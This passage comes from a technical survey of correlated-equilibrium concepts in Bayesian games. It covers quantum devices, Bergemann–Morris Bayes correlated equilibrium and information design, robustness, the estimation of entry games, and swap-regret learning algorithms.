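Milchtaich gives a slightly different definition, in which the device offers each player a particular set of measurements. A strategy selects one measurement for each type and turns the result into an action. Every equilibrium of this kind produces a communication equilibrium of the original game. A player who picks the measurement meant for another type is in the same position as one who misreports her type to a mediator, so if she cannot gain by doing this with the device, she cannot gain by lying to the mediator.

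If each player has only one measurement available, the device can produce exactly the SFCEs. If a player can choose between several measurements that don't disturb one another, it can produce exactly the communication equilibria that are also strategy-representable. Producing anything beyond these equilibria requires incompatible measurements, where carrying out one destroys the result that another would have given.

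### What incentives add

In the matching game and the magic square game, all the players want the same outcome, and the best correlation achieves it as often as is physically possible. No player gains by disobeying, so the results concern which behaviour is possible. Milchtaich shows that entangled particles can also help when plans could produce a given behaviour but players would not follow those plans.

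In one of Milchtaich's games, two players have type 0 or 1, all four type pairs are equally likely, and both players always earn the same. If their types are equal, they earn 4 for choosing different actions. If their types differ, they earn 15 for both playing 1. All other outcomes pay 0. In the outcome of interest, each player plays each action half the time. Their actions differ with probability 25/34 when their types are equal, and agree with probability 16/17 when their types differ. Each player expects

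$$\tfrac12 \cdot 4 \cdot \tfrac{25}{34} + \tfrac12 \cdot 15 \cdot \tfrac{8}{17} = 5.$$

This behaviour satisfies all the Bell inequalities, so a mediator can produce it with plans, and it is obedient, so it is an ANFCE. It is not an SFCE. Under the plans that Milchtaich constructs, a player is sometimes told to play 0 whatever her type. She can then infer that the other player's plan also prescribes a single action for all types, and whichever action that is, she does better by playing 1. Infinitely many other distributions over plans lead to the same behaviour, but Milchtaich used a linear program to check them all and found that this deviation raises her payoff under every one.

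A single pair of entangled particles solves the problem. Each player measures her particle in a direction that depends on her type and plays according to the result. Her measurement destroys the result that the other direction would have given, so she never sees an instruction for her other type. Nobody has to enforce this, whereas with sealed envelopes somebody had to stop a player from opening more than one.

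Entangled particles can also provide a deterrent that plans cannot. In another of Milchtaich's games, both players earn 1 if their actions match and −1 if they differ. The type pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 0.3, (1, 1) has probability 0.4, and (0, 0) never occurs. In the outcome of interest, the average product of the actions is $\sqrt3/2 \approx 0.87$ when the types differ and $-1/2$ when both are 1.

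A player of type 1 is tempted to behave as type 0, since that would make her actions match more often when the other player has type 1. To deter her, the lie must lower her payoff when the other player has type 0. Both players then claim to have type 0, and the lie is deterred only if $E_{00}$ is at most about −0.955. But given the other three values, the Bell inequalities require $E_{00}$ to be at least about −0.768. A mediator who prepares plans and hands out the entry for each reported type therefore cannot achieve the outcome. The entangled particles in Milchtaich's example can, because they make $E_{00}$ equal to −1. Players who follow their instructions never see what happens when both claim to have type 0, and plans could have produced everything they do see.

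Both examples require whoever builds the device to limit what the players can measure, as well as supply the particles. In the first, player 2 can measure in only two directions. If she could choose any direction, she could raise both players' expected payoff from 5 to about 5.6. In the second, free choice of measurement would let a player raise type 1's contribution to their expected payoff from about 0.06 to about 0.21. Neither arrangement is therefore an equilibrium under the definition that Auletta and colleagues use, which lets players measure their particles however they like.

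Incentives can also remove the advantage entirely. Suppose that two players' payoffs add up to an amount that depends only on their types. Each player can report a fixed type, ignore the advice, and secure the payoff she could guarantee on her own. These two guaranteed payoffs add up to the expected amount, so Auletta and colleagues conclude that no communication equilibrium can give either player more. Since quantum correlated equilibria produce communication equilibria, entangled particles cannot change the payoffs in such a game either.

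## Bergemann and Morris's Bayes correlated equilibrium

Payoffs in a game can depend on facts that no player knows. Two oil companies may each have an estimate of how much oil a field holds, but even both estimates together would not reveal the true amount. Under every definition so far, the mediator's advice can depend at most on the estimates. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris let it depend on the amount of oil as well. Their equilibria include all Bayesian solutions and often more. They also describe all the outcomes that could occur without a mediator in a Bayes Nash equilibrium (BNE) if the players had information that an outsider cannot see.

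### The basic game and the information structure

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, split a Bayesian game into a basic game and an information structure. The basic game consists of the players, their actions, a finite set of payoff states $\omega$, a prior $\psi(\omega)$, and the payoffs $v_i(\omega; a)$. The information structure consists of the players' possible types and the probability $\tau(\theta \mid \omega)$ of each type profile in each state. For the oil companies, the auction rules and the possible amounts of oil belong to the basic game, while the accuracy of the estimates belongs to the information structure, so better surveying equipment would change only the information structure.

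The Bayesian games used earlier fit this description. If payoffs depend directly on the types, $\omega$ is the type profile. If the types do not fully determine $\omega$, the earlier payoff $v_i(\theta; a)$ is the expected value of $v_i(\omega; a)$ given $\theta$.

A recommendation rule now gives a probability $\pi(\theta, \omega; a)$ for each action profile, given the types and the state. It is a Bergemann–Morris BCE if, for every player $i$, type $\theta_i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$,

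$$\sum_{\omega} \sum_{\theta_{-i}} \sum_{a_{-i}} \psi(\omega)\,\tau(\theta \mid \omega)\,\pi(\theta, \omega; a)\,\big[v_i(\omega; a_i, a_{-i}) - v_i(\omega; a_i', a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

This is the obedience condition for a Bayesian solution with an extra sum over $\omega$, because the advice may now give a player information about the state. Players don't report their types, so there is no truthfulness condition. The inequalities are linear in $\pi$, so the equilibria form a convex set, and a linear program can find the best one for any objective.

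The mediator's advice can depend on the state even if the mediator never learns the state. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders a diagnostic test. The doctor does not know the patient's condition, but the condition affects the result.

### A firm that would never invest

The same survey uses an investment game with one player, a firm that decides whether to invest. The state is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing pays 1/2 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and not investing pays 0. With no information about the state, the firm expects $(\tfrac12 - 1)/2 = -\tfrac14$ from investing, so it does not invest. A government wants the firm to invest as often as possible. It cannot pay or force the firm, but it can decide what the firm learns about the state.

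Let $p_G$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the government recommends investing in the good and the bad state. The firm obeys a recommendation to invest if

$$\tfrac12\, p_G \cdot \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\, p_B \cdot 1 \ge 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p_B \le \tfrac12\, p_G.$$

It obeys a recommendation not to invest if $p_B \le (1 + p_G)/2$, which follows from the first condition. The Bergemann–Morris BCEs therefore form a triangle with three corners. At one, the firm never invests. At another, it invests exactly when the state is good. At the third, $p_G = 1$ and $p_B = 1/2$, and the firm invests with probability

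$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34.$$

No obedient rule does better, since $p_G$ cannot exceed 1. To reach 3/4, the government always recommends investing when the state is good and does so with probability 1/2 when it is bad. A firm that hears "invest" believes the state is good with probability 2/3, so its expected payoff from investing is $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = 0$, which is just enough to make it obey. The firm is no better off than with no information. If it always knew the state, it would invest half the time and its expected payoff would be 1/4.

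The government has to commit to the rule before it learns the state. Otherwise it would also recommend investing when the state is bad, and a firm that expected this would ignore the advice. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow popularized this one-player problem in 2011 as "Bayesian persuasion", using the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge.

With two firms, the government must also decide whether to give both the same advice. Suppose each firm earns an extra 0.1 from investing when the other invests too. The government then does best by publicly announcing "invest" in the good state, and with probability 2/3 in the bad state. Each firm invests with probability 5/6 overall, more than a single firm would, because a firm that hears "invest" expects the extra 0.1. If each firm instead earns 0.1 less from investing when the other invests too, private advice is better. In the bad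 state, the government tells only firm 1 to invest with probability 0.4, only firm 2 with probability 0.4, and neither with probability 0.2. Each firm then invests with probability 0.7 overall.

### Why extra information produces exactly these outcomes

Bergemann and Morris's main theorem is that a recommendation rule is a Bergemann–Morris BCE if and only if players who see their types, and possibly further signals, could behave the same way in a BNE. The further signals can be of any kind, such as a newspaper report or a rumour about what a rival knows.

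To prove one direction, suppose that each player $i$ sees her type and a message $m_i$. The messages have probability $\kappa(m \mid \theta, \omega)$, and in a BNE player $i$ responds by playing $a_i$ with probability $\beta_i(a_i \mid \theta_i, m_i)$. The resulting behaviour is

$$\pi(\theta, \omega; a) = \sum_{m} \kappa(m \mid \theta, \omega) \prod_{i} \beta_i(a_i \mid \theta_i, m_i).$$

As in the revelation principle, player $i$ cannot gain by disobeying if she learns only the recommended action $a_i$ and not the message that led to it, so $\pi$ is obedient.

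For the converse, take any obedient $\pi$ and let each player's further signal be her recommended action. If the others follow their signals, obedience means player $i$ can do no better than follow hers. Following the signals is therefore a BNE that produces $\pi$.

The theorem guarantees that one suitable BNE exists, but the same information may allow others. Suppose two firms each earn 1/2 if both invest, −1 from investing alone and 0 from staying out, except that in a rare state with probability $\delta$, firm 1 earns 1/2 from investing whatever firm 2 does. Only firm 1 knows the state. In one BNE both firms always invest, so a government that can choose the equilibrium need not tell them anything. In another, firm 1 invests only in the rare state and firm 2 never does. A government that expects the worst equilibrium can make both firms invest with a probability of only about $2\delta$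 with carefully designed private signals, or about $1.5\delta$ with a public announcement.

### Prediction without knowing what players know

An economist can often observe what firms do, and sometimes what they earn, but an information structure is "in the agents' minds", as Bergemann and Morris (2013) write in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*. Small changes to an assumed information structure can change the equilibrium a great deal. The theorem lets the analyst specify only the information that players certainly have. The Bergemann–Morris BCEs then give every outcome that could arise in a BNE if players know that much or more. Anything that holds in all of these equilibria is a prediction that doesn't depend on guessing what else the players know.

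Such predictions can be weak. Suppose a monopolist with no production costs sells to customers who value its product at 1, 2 or 3, in equal proportions. If it knows only the proportions, it charges 2 and earns 4/3 per customer, while customers gain 1/3 on average. If it also has data about individual customers, it can charge different prices to different groups. It cannot earn less than 4/3, since it could ignore the data, and customers cannot lose, since they need not buy. The total gain cannot exceed the average value of 2. Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Morris proved in 2015 that every combination of profit and customer gain within these limits is possible with some data.

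The following groups show how much can vary even when the seller's profit stays at 4/3:

| Share of all customers | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Most profitable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the seller charges each group the highest price in the last column, customers gain nothing. If it charges the lowest, everyone buys and customers gain 2/3 on average. To make a more precise prediction, an analyst has to know something about the seller's data.

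### Individual sufficiency

Suppose that the firm in the investment game does its own research and receives a signal that is correct with probability $q$ in either state. The government sees the signal and can add information, but it cannot make the firm forget what it has learned. The possible probabilities of investment are now:

| Accuracy of the firm's signal, $q$ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
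| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The range does not change up to $q = 2/3$, because the firm would not invest on a favourable signal alone. As $q$ rises further, the range shrinks until only one outcome is left.

In a BNE without further signals, better research would also give the firm new options, such as investing only when its signal is favourable. The government could supply the same information, so the Bergemann–Morris BCEs already include what the firm could do with it. Better research therefore only makes the firm harder to persuade.

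For one player, this agrees with an order that David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s, in which one source of information is at least as good as another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Better information shrinks the set of possible outcomes (joint distributions of states and actions) in every decision problem. If neither source is at least as good as the other, each allows outcomes in some problem that the other rules out.

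For several players, Bergemann and Morris replace Blackwell's order with individual sufficiency. Let $\theta$ be the type profile under an information structure $S$ and $\theta'$ the type profile under another structure $S'$. Then $S$ is individually sufficient for $S'$ if there is a way to draw $\theta$ and $\theta'$ together, without changing the distribution of either in any state, such that

$$\Pr(\theta_i' \mid \theta, \omega) = \Pr(\theta_i' \mid \theta_i) \qquad \text{for every player } i.$$

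A player who knows $\theta_i$ would thus learn nothing from $\theta_i'$ about the state or the others' types under $S$. Bergemann and Morris prove that this holds exactly when, in every basic game, each outcome possible under $S$ is also possible under $S'$.

One half of the proof starts with an obedient rule for $S$ and players who know only their types under $S'$. The mediator sees $\theta'$ and $\omega$, draws $\theta$ conditional on them, and gives the advice the rule prescribes for $\theta$. A player who knew both $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ would obey, since $\theta_i'$ adds nothing to the information that made her obey under $S$. She knows only $\theta_i'$ and her advice, so her expected gain from disobeying is an average, over the possible values of $\theta_i$, of gains that are not positive.

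The outcomes an information structure allows depend on what each player knows, not on what the players could work out together. Suppose $\omega$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two players receive the coin-toss messages from the discussion of belief invariance, which match if $\omega = 0$ and differ if $\omega = 1$. Neither player learns anything about $\omega$ from their own message. This structure and one with no signals are individually sufficient for each other, so they allow the same outcomes in every basic game. In general, two structures are equivalent in this way when they give the players the same beliefs about the state, the same beliefs about one another's beliefs, and so on.

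### Place among the other definitions

If the type profile determines the state, a mediator who knows the types gains nothing from also knowing $\omega$, and a Bergemann–Morris BCE is the same as a Bayesian solution. In other games, the Bayesian solutions are the Bergemann–Morris BCEs in which the advice is independent of $\omega$ given the types. In the original investment game, the firm has only one type, so the only Bayesian solution is never to invest, while a Bergemann–Morris BCE can raise the probability of investment to 3/4.

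The difference disappears if we add a player who knows $\omega$ but has only one action. The type profile then determines the state, and the Bayesian solutions of the enlarged game are the Bergemann–Morris BCEs of the original. Without such a player, it is strange to assume a mediator who knows something that no player knows. Bergemann and Morris concede that the assumption "seems contrived" as a starting point, but justify it by the theorem, which needs exactly this much freedom to cover all possible information.

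It still matters whether the mediator can see the players' types. With $q = 0.8$, the government achieves an investment probability of 0.65 by always recommending investment to a firm with a favourable signal. If the signal is unfavourable, it recommends investment whenever the state is good and one time in eight when it is bad. If the government had to ask the firm about its signal, a firm with a favourable signal would lie. Honest reporting earns it 0.2 on average, while following the advice meant for an unfavourable signal would earn it 0.375, because that advice is much more informative about the state. If the firm can lie, the highest possible probability of investment is 0.58. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) therefore treats the Bergemann–Morris BCE as the benchmark for a mediator who can verify reports directly.

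In this example, a government that cannot even ask about the signal also achieves 0.58. Bergemann and Morris show that asking never helps when there is one player with two actions and two states, but that it can help if the firm may also make a smaller investment. If the mediator has no information beyond the players' types, the outcomes are Bayesian solutions when it sees the types, communication equilibria when it asks for them, and strategic-form correlated equilibria when it does neither. The agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium does not correspond naturally to any of these cases, which fits Fujii's complaint that no realistic mediator would produce one.

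Forges's more general model of 1993, which she called a "universal Bayesian approach", does not fix the types in advance. A player with no given type has nothing to report, and a plan for her contains only one action, which helps explain why the definitions become equivalent in that model. In Bergemann and Morris's terms, Forges's universal Bayesian solution consists of the equilibria that would arise if the players started with no information and the advice could depend only on what their original types jointly reveal.

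### When the model of beliefs is slightly wrong

Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, show that small errors in an analyst's assumed information structure can badly distort BNE predictions. In their example, two players each choose $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Both get a payoff of 1 if they choose the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2, and 0 otherwise. In the analyst's model, the two states are equally likely and the players know nothing else. Either action then has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever the other player does, so every pair of strategies is a BNE with that expected payoff.

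In the true game, chance draws a number $n$ from 0, 1, 2, … with probability $\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. Odd numbers mean state 1 and positive even numbers mean state 2. If $n = 0$, player 1 is always better off choosing $\alpha$, and player 2 wants to choose differently from player 1. Player 1 learns only which of the groups {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains $n$, and player 2 learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … does. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, $n$ is almost never 0, and the players almost always think states 1 and 2 are about equally likely, as in the analyst's model.

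Yet the true game has only one BNE:

1. At {0}, player 1 chooses $\alpha$.
2. At {0, 1}, player 2 thinks 0 slightly more likely than 1, and so chooses $\beta$.
3. At {1, 2}, player 1 thinks 1 slightly more likely than 2. At 1, player 2 chooses $\beta$ and the actions should match, so player 1 chooses $\beta$ too.
4. At {2, 3}, player 2 thinks 2 slightly more likely than 3. At 2, player 1 chooses $\beta$ and the actions should differ, so player 2 chooses $\alpha$.

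Continuing in this way determines every later choice. The players win at every $n \geq 1$, so their expected payoffs approach 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which is twice their expected payoff in any BNE of the analyst's model.

In the limit, the players are equally likely to choose $\alpha\alpha$ or $\beta\beta$ in state 1, and $\alpha\beta$ or $\beta\alpha$ in state 2. A player learns nothing about the state from their own action. The limit is therefore a belief-invariant Bergemann–Morris BCE of the analyst's model, where belief invariance now covers the state as well as the other players' types. The analyst was almost right about what the players believe, but missed the correlation between their types. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) explains that belief-invariant equilibria are equivalent to BNEs in which the players may also observe a correlating device, so they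 allow for such correlation.

Morris and Ui call a belief-invariant equilibrium robust if every game close enough to the analyst's model has a belief-invariant equilibrium close to it. Some games have a potential, a single function whose changes reflect what any player gains by switching actions. Morris and Ui find that in these games, the belief-invariant equilibria that maximize the expected potential form a robust set. When the players have identical payoffs, the common payoff is a potential, and in the example only the limit outcome maximizes it. A BNE of a potential game is also robust if it is the only BNE that maximizes the potential and each player gains more from a higher action when others choose higher actions.

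### Estimating a game without assuming what firms know

Economists who estimate how much competition hurts firms usually have to assume what the firms know about one another. Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, show how a wrong assumption can bias the estimate, using an example in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns an amount drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a competitor's entry subtracts 1/2 from it. If both firms know both amounts, they both enter only when each amount exceeds 1/2, which happens with probability 1/16. If each firm knows only its own amount, it enters when that amount exceeds 1/5, and both enter with probability 4/25. An analyst who saw both firms enter 4/25 of the time and wrongly assumed that they knew both amounts would conclude that a competitor's entry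 subtracts only 1/5.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni assume instead that each firm knows at least its own payoff and the distribution of the others' payoffs. They keep every set of payoff parameters for which some Bergemann–Morris BCE matches the observed behaviour. By the equivalence theorem, these are exactly the parameters that could explain the data under some information structure in which firms know at least this much. Because the set of equilibria is convex, they also don't need to model which equilibrium the firms play in each market.

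They apply the method to supermarkets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013, to find out whether large shopping malls drive out local shops. The data cover 484 local markets and stores of at least 1,500 square metres. The players are three groups of chains: cooperatives, independent Italian companies and French multinationals. A mall counts as large if it has at least 50 shops, including a supermarket.

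Without strong assumptions about information, the 95% confidence set does not show whether malls help or hurt any of the three groups. If the firms are assumed to know everything about one another's payoffs, the estimates imply that malls hurt two of the three. This assumption also makes competition between the chains look milder, as in the two-firm example. Assuming instead that each firm knows only its own payoff gives very weak or even positive effects of competition, which makes little economic sense.

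The choice of assumption also affects what a regulator would conclude. Eight small markets had a large mall and no other supermarket. With complete information, the model predicts that removing the malls would substantially increase the chance that at least two of the groups enter. With the weaker assumptions, removing the malls might or might not have this effect.

Because of this caution, many different parameters can remain consistent with the data. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) narrows the range by also requiring that firms not want to change their choices after seeing what their rivals have done. In its two-firm entry example, this rules out substantially more parameters than the Bergemann–Morris BCE does under the same assumptions about information. The requirement makes sense for shops that have operated side by side for years, but much less for sealed bids, which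 bidders cannot revise after seeing the others.

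## Which equilibria players can learn or compute

A mediator has to find an equilibrium before recommending it, and players without a mediator have to reach one by themselves. Under complete information, correlated equilibria are easy to compute and to learn. In Bayesian games, the difficulty depends on the definition. Players who learn from experience can quickly reach agent-normal-form correlated equilibria (ANFCEs), and even the smaller set of ANFCEs that are also communication equilibria. Nobody knows an equally fast way to reach strategic-form correlated equilibria (SFCEs), and Bayes Nash equilibria (BNEs) are at least as hard to find as SFCEs.

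### Regret and swap regret

Suppose that players repeat a game of complete information for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, each player $i$ chooses a distribution $\pi_i^t$ over actions, independently of the others, and then learns what distributions the others chose. Her regret is how much more she could have earned in hindsight. External regret compares her earnings with those from the best single action, played in every round. Swap regret lets her revise each of her actions separately, using the best rule $\phi : A_i \to A_i$:

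$$R_i^T = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[v_i(\phi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v_i(a^t)\big] \Big).$$

For example, a commuter takes the bus on odd days and the train on even days, and would have earned these payoffs:

| | Bus | Train | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd days (takes the bus)** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Even days (takes the train)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The commuter averages 3/4, and no single option would have averaged more than 1/2, so they have no external regret. But cycling whenever they took the bus would have raised the average to 1, so their swap regret is 1/4 per day.

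Low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium almost by definition. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the players' joint distributions over the $T$ rounds. Dividing the sum above by $T$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}\big[v_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}\big[v_i(a)\big],$$

which is what player $i$ would gain by using $\phi$ to disobey a mediator who draws advice from $\bar\pi$. The most she could gain is therefore exactly $R_i^T / T$. If every player's swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

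The players choose independently in each round, so any correlation in their average play comes from how their choices change over time. If the two drivers at the junction take turns going, neither has any swap regret, and their average play is the same as with the traffic light. Play in any one round need not be close to equilibrium, and average play need not converge to a single equilibrium.

In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour gave a general method for keeping swap regret low. For each action, the player runs a separate learning procedure with low external regret, which suggests what to play instead of that action. She then plays a distribution over actions that stays the same when every action is replaced as its procedure suggests. With $N$ actions, this keeps swap regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, and *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret*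 gives a lower bound of the same order. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ this way takes about $N \log N/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

### A regret for each class

In round $t$ of a repeated Bayesian game, player $i$ chooses a distribution $\pi_i^t(\theta_i)$ over actions for each of her types. Let $u_i^t(\theta_i, a_i)$ be the expected payoff to type $\theta_i$ from action $a_i$, given how the others play. Fujii assumes that the player learns all these values after each round, including those for types she did not have. This is a strong assumption for real bidders or drivers, but not when a computer simulates the players.

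Fujii defines a version of swap regret for each of three equilibrium classes. They differ in what the player may change in hindsight. If $s_i$ is the plan she drew in some round, the revised action of type $\theta_i$ is:

| Regret | Revised action | Average play approaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Type-wise swap regret** | $\phi(\theta_i, s_i(\theta_i))$ | ANFCEs |
| **Untruthful swap regret** | $\phi(\theta_i, s_i(\psi(\theta_i)))$ | Communication equilibria that are strategy-representable |
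| **Strategy swap regret** | $\phi_{SF}(s_i)(\theta_i)$ | SFCEs |

Written out, untruthful swap regret is

$$R_{US,i}^T = \max_{\psi,\,\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i \sim \rho_i}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i^t(\psi(\theta_i))}\big[u_i^t(\theta_i, \phi(\theta_i, a_i))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i^t(\theta_i)}\big[u_i^t(\theta_i, a_i)\big] \Big].$$

Here there is no mediator to lie to, so $\psi$ describes one type copying another type's play. A player might think, "When I had type A, I should have played what I played as type B."

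The guessing game shows the difference. Suppose that player 2 alternates between 1 and 2, type A of player 1 always plays 0, and type B always matches player 2. The average play is the target outcome. Player 1 has no type-wise swap regret, because type A always plays the same action and could not earn more than 1/2 with any other fixed action. But type A would earn 1 in every round by copying type B. Since player 1 has type A half the time, her untruthful swap regret is 1/4 per round.

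Strategy swap regret can be positive even when untruthful swap regret is zero. This happens in the game where type B's and type C's entries each give half the information that type A needs, if player 2 cycles through the four numbers and player 1 follows the four rows of the plan table. Copying B or C alone does not help type A, and untruthful swap regret is zero. A player who could see B's and C's actions together would match every time as type A, so strategy swap regret is 1/6 per round.

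### Why average play is a communication equilibrium

The proof for untruthful swap regret compares a learner who copies another type with a player who lies to a mediator. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average type-wise distribution over $T$ rounds, and suppose that a mediator draws recommendations from it after hearing the players' reports. A player $i$ who has type $\theta_i$ but reports $\psi(\theta_i)$ gets the recommendations for the type profile $(\psi(\theta_i), \theta_{-i})$. In round $t$ the players chose independently, so at this type profile:

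1. Player $i$'s action comes from $\pi_i^t(\psi(\theta_i))$, which is how her other type played.
2. The others' actions come from $\pi_{-i}^t(\theta_{-i})$, just as they would have done had she been honest.

If she lies according to $\psi$ and disobeys according to $\phi$, her expected payoff is therefore the average over rounds of the first term in the definition of $R_{US,i}^T$. She can gain at most $R_{US,i}^T / T$ over being honest and obedient, so $\bar\pi$ is an $\epsilon$-communication equilibrium with $\epsilon = \max_i R_{US,i}^T / T$.

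It is also strategy-representable, because players who choose independently in each round produce a mixture of type-wise product distributions. Independent learners therefore win the matching game at most 3/4 of the time on average.

Low regret guarantees an equilibrium, but the players may still do worse than 3/4. If both toss a fair coin in every round, they win only half the time, yet neither has any regret of any kind.

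### Fujii's algorithm

A player with many types has a very large number of rules $(\psi, \phi)$ to consider. Fujii's algorithm avoids checking them one by one by treating them as matrices. Let $x(\theta_i, a_i)$ be the probability that type $\theta_i$ plays $a_i$. After the player applies $(\psi, \phi)$, type $\theta_i$ plays $a_i$ with probability

$$\sum_{a_i' :\, \phi(\theta_i, a_i') = a_i} x(\psi(\theta_i), a_i').$$

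This is linear in $x$, so every rule corresponds to a matrix $Q$ that turns the behaviour $x$ into $Qx$. If there are two types, A and B, and the rule is that A copies B while B stays the same, then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q\begin{pmatrix} x_A \\ x_B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x_B \\ x_B \end{pmatrix}.$$

A random choice among rules corresponds to an average of their matrices. In each round, the player does the following:

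1. A learning procedure with low external regret proposes a matrix $Q^t$.
2. The player finds a behaviour $x^t$ that this matrix leaves unchanged, so that $Q^t x^t = x^t$, and plays it.
3. After seeing the rewards, the procedure works out what every matrix $Q$ would have earned if applied to $x^t$, and updates its next proposal.

If the proposal is that type A should copy type B, for instance, the player makes both types behave alike, so following the proposal would change nothing. There is always a behaviour that the proposal leaves unchanged, and the player can find one by computing an eigenvector.

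The second step is what makes the method work. Let $\bar u^t$ list the rewards $u_i^t$, each multiplied by the probability of its type, so that the player's expected reward in round $t$ is the inner product $\langle x^t, \bar u^t\rangle$. Because $x^t = Q^t x^t$,

$$R_{US,i}^T = \max_Q \sum_t \langle Q x^t, \bar u^t\rangle - \sum_t \langle x^t, \bar u^t\rangle = \max_Q \sum_t \langle Q x^t, \bar u^t\rangle - \sum_t \langle Q^t x^t, \bar u^t\rangle.$$

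The last expression is the external regret of the procedure that proposes the matrices. External regret is much easier to control than swap regret. Geoffrey Gordon and his co-authors had already used this reduction for other kinds of deviation in 2008.

The remaining task is to learn a good matrix, which Fujii splits into many smaller tasks. For each of the player's types, one learner chooses which type to copy. For each combination of a type, a type to copy and an action of the copied type, another learner chooses the replacement action. This makes $|\Theta_i| + |\Theta_i|^2 |A_i|$ learners. A player with twenty types and two actions has 1,048,576 plans but needs only 820 learners.

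### How fast it learns

Let $m = |\Theta_i|$ be the number of types and $k = |A_i|$ the number of actions. In the 2023 version of the paper, Fujii's upper bound on untruthful swap regret is of the order of

$$k\log k + \sqrt{T\,\max(k\log k,\ \log m)}.$$

The number of types appears only inside a logarithm, even though the number of learners grows with its square. For a given type of the player, the learner that chooses which type to copy has $|\Theta_i|$ options, so its external regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log|\Theta_i|}$. The best rule in hindsight copies only one type, so only the $|A_i|$ learners that replace the copied type's actions matter. If one of these actions has total probability $L$ over all the rounds, its learner's regret is of order $\sqrt{L\log|A_i|}$. These totals add up to $T$, so the combined regret of these learners is at most of order $\sqrt{T|A_i|\log|A_i|}$.

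Ignoring constant factors, a player with twenty types and two actions needs about 300 rounds to reduce her average regret to 0.1. With a million types she would need about 1,400 rounds, and each round would take far more computation.

Fujii proves a lower bound of the order of $\sqrt{T\log|\Theta_i|}$, so no algorithm can improve on the dependence on the number of types. Suppose there are two actions, and a coin toss decides which is better for each type in each round. No learner can expect to be right more than half the time. But if the player's types have behaved differently from one another, she can look back and pick, for each type, whichever of the $|\Theta_i|$ types' records of play would have been best to copy. By luck alone, that record will have been right in about $\sqrt{T\log|\Theta_i|}$ more rounds than expected.

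A learner could avoid this by making all her types behave alike. Fujii therefore adds types for which behaving alike would lower her reward, including one for which the first action is better in every round and another for which the second is. The learner cannot tell which types these are until late in the game, because other types have the same rewards up to that point. She has to treat types differently as soon as their rewards diverge, which produces enough different records for the lower bound to hold.

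Simulating the learners is one way to compute an equilibrium. With many players, there are too many type profiles to average the rewards exactly, but the simulation can estimate them by sampling. Fujii's algorithm therefore finds an approximate communication equilibrium in polynomial time with high probability. Because the algorithm's average play is representable, the result is also an approximate ANFCE.

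### Why SFCEs are harder

A player could aim for an SFCE by treating each plan as an action and using Blum and Mansour's method. But there are $|A_i|^{|\Theta_i|}$ plans, so the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of types. With twenty types and two actions, reaching an error of 0.1 would take over a billion rounds. Minimizing internal regret, which counts only the gain from replacing one plan with another, does not help either. Fujii shows that choosing plans at random already makes this regret tiny.

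Fujii's 2023 paper left open whether players can reach SFCEs in polynomial time. In 2024, Yuval Dagan and co-authors, and separately Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, partly answered this with new algorithms for swap regret. The number of rounds depends on the number of plans only through its logarithm, $|\Theta_i|\log|A_i|$, but grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The algorithms therefore run in polynomial time for any fixed error, such as 0.1.

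The player learns at several speeds at once. With $d$ levels and blocks of length $M$, the slowest learner changes its behaviour $M$ times in the whole game. Between consecutive changes, a learner on the next level changes $M$ times, and so on, for $M^d$ rounds in total. In each round, the player picks a level at random and draws a plan from that level's current behaviour.

Suppose the player looks back at one level and replaces its plans. During any period in which that level's behaviour stays fixed, the replacement can earn no more than the best single plan for that period. The next level was learning during the same period, so it earned almost as much as that best plan. Revising a level would therefore gain the player at most slightly more than the amount by which the next level out-earned it. Summed over all the levels, the differences in earnings between successive levels cancel except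 at the two ends, so the average gain is at most $1/d$ plus the learners' external regret per step.

In a Bayesian game, each of these learners can choose separately for each type. Its external regret per step is then of the order of $\sqrt{\log|A_i|/M}$, whatever the number of types. Setting $d$ to about $1/\epsilon$ and $M$ to about $\log|A_i|/\epsilon^2$ gives

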